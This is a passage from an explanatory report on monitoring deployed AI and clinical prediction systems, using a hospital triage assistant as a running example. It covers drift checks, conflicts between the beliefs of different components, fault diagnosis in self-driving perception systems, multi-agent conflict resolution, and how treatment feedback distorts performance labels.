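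Probes are difficult to interpret, though. Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, but also whether a typical doctor would agree with it, so a probe built on the negation rule could detect the doctor's opinion instead of truth. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change accordingly. Both probing and this test require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

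### Asking the same questions every day

The hospital could use a consistency check to measure drift. It would store, say, 100 old cases, write a set of linked questions about each, and ask the assistant those questions every night in separate sessions. For each case, the linear program gives the largest guaranteed profit, and the average across cases is that night's observation. The hospital can compute this average without labels, and because it lies between 0 and 1, the anytime-valid methods for bounded losses apply to it.

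A lasting rise in the score would point to a system change, as it would when the hospital reruns an AI judge on stored cases. But because the test uses the same cases every night, it cannot detect changes in the world, such as the opening of the chest-pain clinic. Writing new questions about each day's patients would not reliably solve this, and if Jev is typical, a run of uncertain cases would then raise the score even if the model had not changed.

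Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that such a measure could be sensitive. Of the 105 pairs among their 15 models, guaranteed profit clearly separated 101, while the Brier score on the same questions separated 32. If a vendor swapped one model for another, the change might therefore be easier to detect by measuring coherence than by measuring accuracy. Their estimate for GPT-OSS-120B, from 100 stock-days with 14 questions asked five times, had a standard error of about 0.0003. Comparing two independent samples of that size gives 80% power to detect a rise from 0.0021 to about 0.0034. Repeating the same questions should reveal smaller changes, since the choice of cases no longer adds noise.

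Kaplan's work shows how to calibrate a fixed set of questions. The hospital would run the questions twice on the unchanged assistant to learn how much the score varies between runs, then on deliberately damaged copies to learn how large a fault must be for the questions to detect it.

A lower incoherence score does not necessarily mean that a model's answers have improved. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that searched for profitable bets. Incoherence on negation fell about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with a model whose answers carried no information. Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented this. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had near-zero incoherence but was almost totally confident on most questions. A monitor should therefore record the spread of the answers and raise an alarm if they all move towards 50% or towards certainty.

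No published study appears to have tested a fixed set of linked questions as a drift alarm over weeks or months. The closest test looked at single conversations, with discouraging results. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn conversations that required tracking something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had one exact answer. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini changed over 30 conversations.

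| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Absence of contradictions between reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of wording between repeated answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The models lost most of their accuracy within 20 turns. Agreement between repeated answers fell later and much less, and the wording of the answers became more similar. A model with the wrong number of crates in a warehouse can reason from that number without contradicting itself. None of the measures gave a reliable early warning across the models.

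Şenol's measures compare repeated answers and neighbouring steps of reasoning, which is a weaker test than a Dutch book over linked questions. The models tested were also fairly old. A single conversation is also too short to reveal small changes in accuracy. In simulations, a monitor with the correct answers for one 100-turn conversation could reliably detect a fall in accuracy only if it was at least about 50 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations lowered this threshold to 10 points.

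Şenol suggests comparing answers given with and without the conversation history, but did not test this. The triage assistant could answer a question about the woman at the end of a long exchange with the nurse, then answer the same question in a new session that contains only verified facts about her. If the first answer depends on an earlier mistake in the conversation, the second should differ.

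## How can the beliefs of different components be compared?

The triage assistant's components hold incompatible beliefs about the woman with the head injury, but in different forms. The document reader stores "warfarin 3 mg daily" from her doctor's letter. The risk model produces no statement about blood thinners, but calculates as if the blank in her prescription table meant "no". A program that looked only for a statement and its exact opposite would miss the conflict.

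A comparison takes six steps:

1. Extract each component's belief. For the document reader, this is the stored field. For the risk model, it is the value that enters the calculation, which is 0 for "blood thinner".
2. Translate the beliefs into a common vocabulary, such as "takes a blood thinner: yes, no or unknown". This needs a rule that warfarin is a blood thinner. The letter becomes "yes", the blank in the table "unknown", and the risk model's 0 "no".
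3. Align the beliefs in time and reference, so that they concern the same patient, the same drug and the same date.
4. Test whether they can all be true. "Yes" and "unknown" are compatible, so the letter doesn't contradict the table. It does contradict the risk model.
5. Find out which component is wrong. The conflict alone doesn't settle this, since the letter may be out of date.
6. Resolve the conflict with new evidence, for example by calling her pharmacy, and correct every component that relied on the wrong belief.

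### False conflicts from units and clocks

Mistakes in translation and alignment make beliefs that agree appear to conflict. Suppose the pharmacy's system lists the woman's warfarin as 21 mg a week and another component lists it as 3 mg a day. A program that compares only the numbers finds a sevenfold difference, even though the doses are the same (3 mg × 7 days = 21 mg).

Clock errors cause the same problem in fast-moving systems. A self-driving car may detect obstacles with a camera and with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 20 metres per second. The camera places it 40 metres along the road, and 0.15 seconds later the lidar places it at 43 metres. If a clock error makes the readings appear simultaneous, a monitor that allows a difference of 2.5 metres will report a conflict, although both sensors are right and the lorry has moved 20 × 0.15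 = 3 metres. The same error can also hide a real conflict. If the lidar wrongly placed the lorry at 40 metres, its reading would match the camera's.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, used this tolerance of 2.5 metres. Before comparing detections from different moments, they shifted each obstacle's position by its speed multiplied by the time gap. They matched one sensor's obstacles to another's by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance.

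### Disagreements that are not faults

Components can disagree because they have different evidence. Suppose 100 patients have the same age and symptoms, and 20 of them have pneumonia. The risk model uses only their structured records and gives each patient a 20% chance of pneumonia. Another model also uses their X-rays. Of the 25 patients with a cloudy X-ray, 15 have pneumonia, so this model gives each of them a 60% chance. Of the 75 with a clear X-ray, 5 have pneumonia, so it gives each of them about a 7% chance. Both models are calibrated, but for a patient with a cloudy X-ray, one gives 20% and the other gives 60%.

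The hospital can still check the models against each other over many patients. If x₁ is what both models see and x₂ is the X-ray, then

P(y | x₁) = E[ P(y | x₁, x₂) | x₁ ]

The risk model's 20% should equal the other model's average estimate over patients with the same records, and it does: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 6.7% = 20%. If the average were 35%, at least one model would be miscalibrated, although the estimates for any single patient could not prove it.

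Sensors that cover different areas also have different evidence. A radar can detect an object outside the lidar's view, so Antonante and colleagues compared only obstacles in the area that both sensors covered.

Components with different roles may also need to treat the same question differently. A safety rule might require the assistant to treat every patient with unknown medication as if she took a blood thinner. This precaution doesn't contradict a model that estimates a 12% chance that she takes one. The extraction step should therefore record whether a value is an observation, a probability or a precaution.

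### Writing the tests as short programs

Once the beliefs are in the same terms, the code that compares them can be a few lines long. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) defines a model assertion as any function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error may be, with 0 meaning no alarm.

One of their assertions compares the outputs of a lidar model and a camera model. It projects the lidar model's three-dimensional box around each vehicle onto the camera image, then looks for a matching box from the camera model. In the simplest version, the score is the number of lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. That version would miss vehicles that only the camera model detects.

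Other assertions compare a model's outputs over time. The developer supplies a way to identify each object, a list of attributes that should stay the same, and a minimum time between changes. In street video, for instance, a car shouldn't vanish for one frame and then reappear. A heart monitor's reading shouldn't switch from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

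Kang and colleagues checked 50 alarms from each of six assertions by hand. The model was wrong in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the assertion, and in 98% for the lidar–camera comparison. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Some of the errors the assertions caught in street video were among the 6% of detections with the highest confidence, so a method that looks for low confidence would miss them. The check did not measure how many errors raised no alarm.

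The assertion that scored 88% looked for objects that appeared only briefly. In its other six alarms, the model was right and the software had confused one object with another, the same kind of alignment error that made the lorry seem to be in two places.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* includes a timeline of how the car's software classified her and the path it predicted she would take.

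| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
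| 1.5 | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never predicted that she would cross. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a monitor that relied on components to report faults would not have raised an alert.

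An assertion that flags any object whose class changes and then changes back could have fired 4.2 seconds before impact, when the classification had gone from "vehicle" to "other" and back to "vehicle". The car was then about 84 metres away, travelling at 45 miles per hour, and could have stopped in roughly half that distance within Uber's own braking limits. But the assertion might also have fired for many harmless objects. Uber was already worried about false alarms and had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard.

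Unstable classification was one of several causes. According to the NTSB's final report, the system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash. Its design left the response to the human operator, who had been watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had changed its software and told investigators that, by its own estimate, the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

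### How many components does it take to find the faulty one?

If two components disagree, at least one is wrong, or the test has made a mistake. Finding the faulty one requires more components. The classical theory of how to do this comes from work that Preparata, Metze and Chien began in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applied the theory to self-driving cars.

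In this theory, every unit is either working or faulty. A working unit gives a correct verdict on any unit it tests, while a faulty unit may give any verdict at all. A system is t-diagnosable if the verdicts always identify exactly which units are faulty, provided that no more than t of them are. With n units, this requires

n ≥ 2t + 1

To see why, suppose there are only 2t units, split into two equal halves, and every unit passes the units in its own half and fails those in the other. Each half has t members, so either could be the faulty one, and the verdicts fit both possibilities equally well. For t = 1, this is two sensors contradicting each other.

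Suppose a car's three motion sensors, A, B and C, measure its acceleration as 0.1, 0.1 and 2.4 metres per second squared. The monitor compares each pair of readings. The table lists the possible explanations for several results.

| A and B | A and C | B and C | If at most one sensor is faulty | If more may be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Differ | Differ | C is faulty | A and B may share an error |
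| Differ | Differ | Agree | A is faulty | B and C may share an error |
| Differ | Differ | Differ | Impossible | At least two are faulty, but any two could be |
| Agree | Agree | Agree | None is faulty | All three may share an error |

The readings match the first row, so the monitor identifies C as faulty. This is correct only if at most one sensor has failed, which the comparison can't confirm. The result would look the same if A and B had frozen at 0.1 while the car was accelerating.

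For the warfarin conflict, the pharmacy's record could serve as the third unit. If it lists warfarin, the hospital has reason to think the risk model's "no" is wrong. But if someone copied the pharmacy record from the doctor's letter, it would add no evidence.

Identifying t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t other units must test each one. In an example from Antonante and colleagues, five processors form a ring in which each tests only the next. Five units are in principle enough to identify two faults, but this ring can identify only one. Suppose processor 5 reports that processor 1 is faulty, processor 1 reports that processor 2 is faulty, and all other tests pass. If at most two processors are faulty, processor 1 must be one of them, so its result for processor 2 is unreliable. No other processor tests processor 2, so it could be working or faulty.

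One more requirement is that, for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units must together test more than p units outside the group. Antonante and colleagues checked this for 11 modules that a self-driving car might use to work out its own position. Eleven modules would allow up to five faults, but one module has only two others testing it, which lowers the limit to two. Two faults would also require every group of eight modules to test at least two modules outside the group, and one such group tests only one. The system can therefore guarantee to identify only a single fault.

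Comparing results over time can raise the number of faults that tests can identify. Three of the 11 modules produce results 100 times a second, and at any one moment their tests can identify one fault. Over three successive moments, with extra tests between them, the tests can identify three faults among the nine results. However, the theory treats each result as a separate unit, so a module that stays broken for all three moments counts as three faults and reaches the limit by itself. The gain is therefore largest for brief faults.

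### Finding faults in simulated driving

In the later study, Antonante and colleagues tried these ideas in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored four modules: obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion module that combines their results. For each pair of modules, they tested whether both found the same number of obstacles, placed them within 2.5 metres of each other and gave them the same class. Three tests for each of the six pairs made 18 in total, which ran every 0.3 seconds.

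They represented the system as a graph. One set of nodes stands for possible faults, such as "the camera has missed an obstacle", and another for the tests. Lines connect each test to the faults that could make it fail. Given a set of results, one method looks for the smallest number of faults that would explain every failed test. Another looks for the most probable set of faults. It assumes that

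P(test passes) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ) over faults present × ∏ (1 − aⱼ) over faults absent

where dᵢ is the chance that the test reacts to fault i, and aⱼ is the chance of a false alarm about fault j. If d is 90% and a is 5%, a test that covers one real fault and one absent fault passes with a probability of 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

The simulated scenes included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned lorry and cars that cut in. The researchers also tried two simple rules. Under the first, they treated both sides as faulty whenever a test failed. Under the second, they treated only the side lower in a fixed order of reliability as faulty. The order was radar, fusion, lidar, camera. The table shows accuracy on 165 sets of test results.

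| Method | Is anything wrong? | Which faults are present? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame both sides | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Blame the less reliable side | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| Smallest set of faults | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Most probable set of faults | 76.7% | 93.3% |

Raising an alarm when any test failed was enough to detect that something was wrong. The probabilistic method did worse at this because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. It was best at identifying the faults, but its lead over the fixed order of reliability was only about 24 of 2,640 decisions, and the fixed order was better at identifying the faulty module. The percentages in the last column make the methods look better than they are, because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic method's precision was 85%, but it found only 67% of the faults present.

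The number of simultaneous faults the system is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliably the tests detect faults. If every test fails whenever something it covers is wrong, the system can identify up to five. If a test can miss faults only when everything it covers is wrong, the limit is three. If a test can miss any fault, there is no guarantee.

In another scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the test comparing them failed, and the monitor correctly identified the camera as the source of the fault 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was moving at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. The monitor raised no false alarms in ten repeats under different light and weather.

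The alarm stopped briefly, though, when the deer left the radar's view and entered the lidar's. Both the lidar and the camera missed it, so their outputs agreed and the test passed. The probability formula handles such cases badly. With the values above, it puts the probability of a pass when both sensors are wrong at only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, but sensors that miss the same deer will pass every time.

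### Conflicts between language-model agents

Language-model agents often work on a problem in parallel, each keeping notes of what it has found. These notes are beliefs in the ordinary sense of the word, and a mistake in them can cause errors in every later step. *ExComm* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, describes a system that compares the notes while the agents are still working.

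The researchers first examined the errors that four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GAIA, a set of tasks that require searching the web and reading files. Three language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the errors using a reference solution.

| Type of error | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent had a different belief on the same point | 71.5% | 67.0% |
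| All the other agents made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| No other agent had addressed the point | 22.9% | 19.4% |

About two-thirds or more of the errors could therefore show up as conflicts. The conflicting belief didn't have to be correct. An error that three of the four agents shared would still count as a conflict if the fourth disagreed, so a majority vote could pick the wrong belief.

After each step, a separate module reads all four sets of notes and lists factual claims that can't all be true. Each entry names the agents, the point in dispute and what each agent wrote. In one example, two agents need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One has 96 and the other stopped at 72. The module tests both numbers with a short program, without assuming that either agent is right, and finds that both are divisible by 6 and 8 and that 96 is larger.

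To remove contradictions about facts, the module sends its answer only to the agents in the dispute. It adds the correction to their notes as a suggestion and leaves the original belief in place. Another module preserves useful differences in approach by comparing the agents' plans and redirecting any that have become too similar.

The system averaged 46.2% accuracy across the tests with Gemini, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, it averaged 62.3%, compared with 57.3% for the best alternative. The next table shows how Gemini's accuracy changed as the researchers added each part of the system.

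| Version | AIME 2024 | GAIA, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent agents | 65.3% | 9.0% |
| Conflict resolution that overwrites beliefs | 68.3% | 8.0% |
| Conflict resolution that adds suggestions | 71.4% | 9.3% |
| The same, with varied plans | 72.5% | 14.8% |

Resolving conflicts produced most of the gain on the mathematics problems, while varying the plans produced nearly all of it on the hardest GAIA tasks. On AIME 2024, the share of errors that agents later corrected rose only from 32.6% to 33.6% with conflict resolution, then to 50.6% with varied plans. Comparing beliefs seems to help most when the agents have reached them in different ways.

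Simply running more agents also helps. Eight independent copies of Gemini scored 66.0% on AIME and 30.6% on GAIA, close to the 66.5% and 32.6% that the full system scored with four agents, but the eight copies cost more to run.

### Turning beliefs into logic programs

A logic solver can search for conflicts more systematically than a language model that reads notes. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, March 2026) describes a simulated city in which three agents deliver food, medicine and security to its districts. Each agent writes down what it believes about its location, its supplies and the districts' needs. The system translates these statements into a logic program, and a solver called Clingo checks them against the rules of the simulation.

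If the statements conflict, the system looks for the smallest group of them that can't all be true. A language model explains that group in ordinary words, and the agent has up to three attempts to revise its beliefs. In the warfarin case, the group would be "she takes warfarin", "warfarin is a blood thinner" and "she takes no blood thinner". Removing any one of them would end the contradiction.

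Kostka and Chudziak's solver checks one agent's beliefs at a time, like the solver checks of linked answers described earlier. To compare components, the hospital would have to put all their beliefs into one program. It would also need to translate missing information carefully. Clingo's language has one kind of negation for statements known to be false and another for statements the program can't prove. Using the wrong one would repeat the risk model's mistake with the blank field.

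The checks had mixed results. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it had both the checks and a prompt to predict the other agents' actions. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the prediction prompt alone, and adding the checks lowered its performance. Kostka and Chudziak measured the districts' health rather than the number of contradictions the solver found, so their results can't show whether the solver missed errors or the agents failed to use its explanations. They do report that vague wording in the agents' statements limited the checks.

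### When the comparison itself is wrong

Every method in this section must work out what each component believes, and this step can fail. In one GAIA task, the conflict-resolving module of *ExComm* confused two units and "corrected" a calculation that was right. The agents still had their original working, noticed the module's mistake and gave the correct answer. If the module had overwritten their beliefs, the error might have spread to all of them.

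Extraction is harder when people talk to each other while they work. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used six recorded dialogues between a searcher inside a building and a director who had an incomplete map and could hear but not see the searcher. After each of 1,142 utterances, three language models listed what both people believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two human annotators did the same from the transcripts, then again with video. The researchers treated the annotations made with video as correct.

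The study sorts discrepancies into four types. In a contradiction, the searcher and director hold opposing beliefs, for instance about which room contains the green box. An omission is a belief that the list should contain but doesn't. An unsupported belief is one that the video neither confirms nor refutes, and a false belief is one that the video shows to be wrong.

The two people can contradict each other without either having reasoned badly, because only the searcher can see the rooms. The researchers also distinguish inference errors from missing evidence. If the searcher finds a box and doesn't mention it, nobody could learn this from the transcript.

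Language models also compared the lists with the correct version. Each model judged its own lists, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the human ones. The researchers then checked the judgments for one dialogue by hand.

| Source of the list | Discrepancies reported | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 | 73% |
| Gemma | 186 | 147 | 79% |
| o3-mini | 177 | 155 | 88% |
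| Human annotators | 187 | 98 | 52% |

Errors in the comparison changed the ranking. The human annotators did slightly worse than Gemma and o3-mini by the judges' counts, but clearly better than all three models by the confirmed counts.

The check covered only discrepancies that the judges had reported, so it can't show how many they missed. To estimate both how many reported conflicts are real and how many real ones are missed, a hospital would need a nurse to read some cases in which the assistant reported a conflict and some in which it reported none.

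## What should follow an alarm?

Suppose the monitor shows that the triage assistant's bed prediction is now wrong for 16% of patients, up from 10% in spring. The alarm doesn't identify the cause. A new clinic, a vendor's update or a new way of recording admissions could have caused the increase, and each would need a different repair. Not everyone who runs a monitor has planned a response. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

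### Finding the cause

The hospital should first check for a measurement change, which means that it now counts errors differently while the patients and the assistant have stayed the same. For example, it may have started to count a night in its observation unit as an admission. To test this, it can rescore the predictions it stored in spring under today's rules. If their error rate rises from 10% to 16%, the new rules explain the alarm.

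Next, the hospital can replay the spring cases through today's assistant. The patients and correct answers are the same as in spring, so any rise in errors beyond normal random variation must come from the system. The replay requires the original letters and tables. If the hospital kept only the fields that the document reader extracted in spring, the replay will skip the document reader and miss any fault in it.

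Spring cases can't show how the assistant handles a kind of patient that first arrived in winter. The hospital should therefore also run the old version on current patients, recording its advice without showing it to the nurses. This gives four error rates, all based on the same rules for counting errors. The table shows these rates for several possible causes.

| Cause | Old version, spring patients | Old version, winter patients | New version, spring patients | New version, winter patients |
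|---|---|---|---|---|
| World change | 10% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| System change | 10% | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Both | 10% | 13% | 12% | 16% |
| An update that fails only on new kinds of patient | 10% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

When both causes contribute, their shares depend on which is counted first. In the third row, the winter patients add 3 points under the old version and the update then adds 3, but if the update is counted first, it adds 2 and the patients add 4. To decide whether to roll back, though, the hospital only needs to compare the two versions on winter patients, where the old one is wrong for 13% and the new one for 16%.

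Comparing the old and new versions on the same patients takes few cases. If the update turns 7% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the formula for paired comparisons gives about 170 cases for 80% power. At 40 labelled patients a day, collecting them takes just over four days. But the comparison requires access to the old version, which the vendor of a hosted model may have withdrawn.

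Splitting the errors by group and by route narrows the search for the cause. A route is the path a case takes through the system, such as the server that handled it or the software that supplied the records. For example, errors rise only among chest-pain patients after the chest-pain clinic opens, which points to the clinic. When the hospital checks many groups, some will look suspect by chance, so it should check any suspect group again on new cases. If components contradict each other, comparing their beliefs can help locate the faulty one.

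When several changes went live at about the same time, engineers can reverse them one at a time and measure the errors each time, much as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt. This fails if two changes each cause the same errors, because reversing one leaves the other in place. Adding each change separately to the old version would reveal both.

### Choosing a response

The investigation takes time, and the errors continue meanwhile. At 40 patients a day, an extra 6 points of error means about 17 more wrong predictions a week. The hospital may be able to tolerate that in bed planning, but not in deciding who needs a brain scan. A reasonable sequence is:

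1. Decide whether the assistant can stay in use during the investigation. If more errors could seriously harm patients, restrict it or switch it off before looking for the cause.
2. Check the measurements. If they explain the alarm, correct the baseline and leave the model alone.
3. Compare the old and new versions on current patients. If the old version is clearly better, roll back.
4. If both versions do badly, find out which patients are affected. Stop using the assistant for them while collecting labels for retraining.
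5. Test the repair on recent cases that played no part in it. Then set a new baseline and restart the monitor.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists similar responses and recommends choosing among them by level of risk. Each response has its own dangers.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | An update caused the fault | The old version may lack security fixes or misread new record formats |
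| Retrain | The patients or the correct answers have changed | New labels may be too few, or the assistant's own advice may have altered them |
| Restrict use | The errors fall on a group that staff can identify | Errors in other groups may go unnoticed |
| Pass cases to people | Staff have time, and the system can pick out doubtful cases | Staff may be overloaded, and confident errors never reach them |
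| Do nothing | The alarm was false or the shift is benign | A real fault continues to cause harm |

Some monitors can help select cases for people to review. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that signals low confidence in real time. But selecting cases by the triage assistant's own confidence would again miss the chest-pain patients.

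Retraining needs enough recent labels. After the clinic opens, a model trained on the spring records will learn the wrong answer for chest pain. If 8 patients with chest pain arrive each day, a month provides only about 240 new examples.

Regular retraining can work well. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Their monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it.

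Retraining also makes drift harder to detect. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it delayed the median alarm by 80 cases after a large shift. After a small shift, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model. Dolin and colleagues warn that continuous updates can fit the model to random fluctuations and lower accuracy without anyone noticing. The cause of a fault is also harder to find when the model keeps changing.

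### When treatment changes the label

Doctors act on a model's predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes that later serve as labels. Suppose the hospital adds an alert for patients who are likely to deteriorate within a day, and it flags 200 patients. Without treatment, 100 of them would deteriorate, so the alert's precision (the share of flagged patients for whom the prediction is right) is 50%. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 60 of the 100 from deteriorating. The other 40 still deteriorate, so the measured precision is 20%. A monitor would raise an alarm, even though the model hasn't changed and the measured precision is lower only because the treatment worked.

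In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They altered the patient records as if the model's alerts had led doctors to treat more patients, some of them successfully. The model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although its predictions didn't change. At 0.24, patients who deteriorated usually had lower scores than those who didn't, as one would expect if doctors rescue nearly everyone the model flags.

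Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such cases, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The model looks accurate because these patients continue to die, even though ECMO might have saved them.

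*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that a model's score can stay stable while the model harms patients, and can fall because the model helps them. To tell whether a model helps, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to the patients without it.

Retraining on altered labels can make a successful alert useless. In the example, flagged patients appear to have a 20% risk of deteriorating in the new data. If the retrained model learns this figure and the alert requires a risk of 30%, similar patients will no longer be flagged. Without treatment, 100 of the next 200 will deteriorate instead of 40.

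Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem using 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model predicts, at 90%. After one round of retraining, specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly identifies, fell by 9% to 39%. Using one model can also distort the data used to build another. When the researchers built a mortality model after introducing one for kidney injury, the mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. They found no updating method that worked in every setting, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model.

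The problem also arises outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes an update to a Scottish model. Family doctors were already seeing the previous version's scores and could change the data by acting on them.

### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

The hospital could withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and measure how well the model performs on them. This gives an accurate estimate, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the alerts. Randomising whole wards or hospitals would show whether the model improves care. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they can take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

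Another option is to monitor only the patients whom doctors choose not to treat. These patients differ from the rest, so their overall error rate is misleading. Feng and colleagues instead compare patients who have the same predicted risk, q. This works if, among such patients, the doctors' choice is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It can also work if doctors use information that the model lacks, provided that the resulting bias stays constant:

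h(q) = P(deteriorates if untreated | q) − P(deteriorates | q, doctor chose not to treat)

Suppose the true risk at q = 40% is 40%, but only 30% of untreated patients deteriorate because doctors treat those who look worst. The bias, h, is 10 points. If the untreated rate later rises to 45% and h is still 10 points, the true risk has also risen 15 points, to 55%. In one simulation, doctors changed how they chose whom to treat just as the risk rose, and the monitor's power dropped by 30%. Detection also took much longer when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the change mainly affected high-risk patients.

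Another method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. An untreated patient who had a 25% chance of going untreated counts as four patients. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that this requires two assumptions when treatment isn't randomised. Doctors' choices must depend only on recorded information, apart from factors unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of patient must have some chance of each treatment option. The second assumption is more likely to fail when a model is accurate, because doctors may then treat almost everyone it flags.

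In that study's simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a change and sometimes among the slowest. The most powerful approach checked whether the model's probabilities were too extreme for any group of patients, and it needed only the first assumption. Randomising treatment sped up detection of some changes and slowed detection of others.

Ansari and colleagues correct the measured precision directly:

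true precision = measured precision − CE / P(alert)

CE is the causal effect of the model on the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, the model prevents 60 cases among 1,000 patients, so CE is −6%. Alerts go to 20% of patients, so the corrected precision is 20% + (6% / 20%), or 50%. If doctors never used the treatment before the model was deployed, CE is the treatment's average effect on treated patients multiplied by the share of patients they treat.

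The hospital must therefore know how well the treatment works. In this example, it prevents deterioration in 30% of treated patients. If the hospital estimated 20% instead, the corrected precision would be 40% rather than 50%. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, but this doesn't show that a real hospital could estimate the treatment effect accurately enough.

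### Separate tests for data change and performance decline

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical monitoring should use separate hypothesis tests for changes in the data and declines in performance, each with stated error rates. The first tests whether the data still come from the same distribution as before deployment, and the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance. A significant change in the data triggers the performance test. If that test finds a decline, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. A benign shift would raise an alarm only in the first test. Stating the error rates also lets a regulator see how likely each test is to raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

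Running the performance test only when the data test detects a change can miss real declines. A vendor's update can double the model's error rate without changing the patients or the correct answers, so the data test would never trigger the performance test. Requiring both tests to detect a problem also reduces power. If the data test detects a change 60% of the time, the performance test detects the decline 80% of the time, and the two are independent, the pair detects it only 48% of the time. The hospital should therefore also run the performance test on its own schedule. Even then, the test's stated error rates apply to the labels as recorded. If treatment has altered those labels, the test can correctly detect a fall in measured precision that isn't caused by a fault in the model.

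Dolin and colleagues object that conformal monitoring can't distinguish a change in inputs from a change in the correct answers. WATCH, described earlier, partly addresses this by using two martingales. Balcarcel and colleagues view continual updating more favourably because a fixed model can't keep up with changes in patients and care, though they too warn that updates can introduce new biases. The proposal also covers only predictive models, not the language model in the triage assistant.

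### What practitioners told NIST

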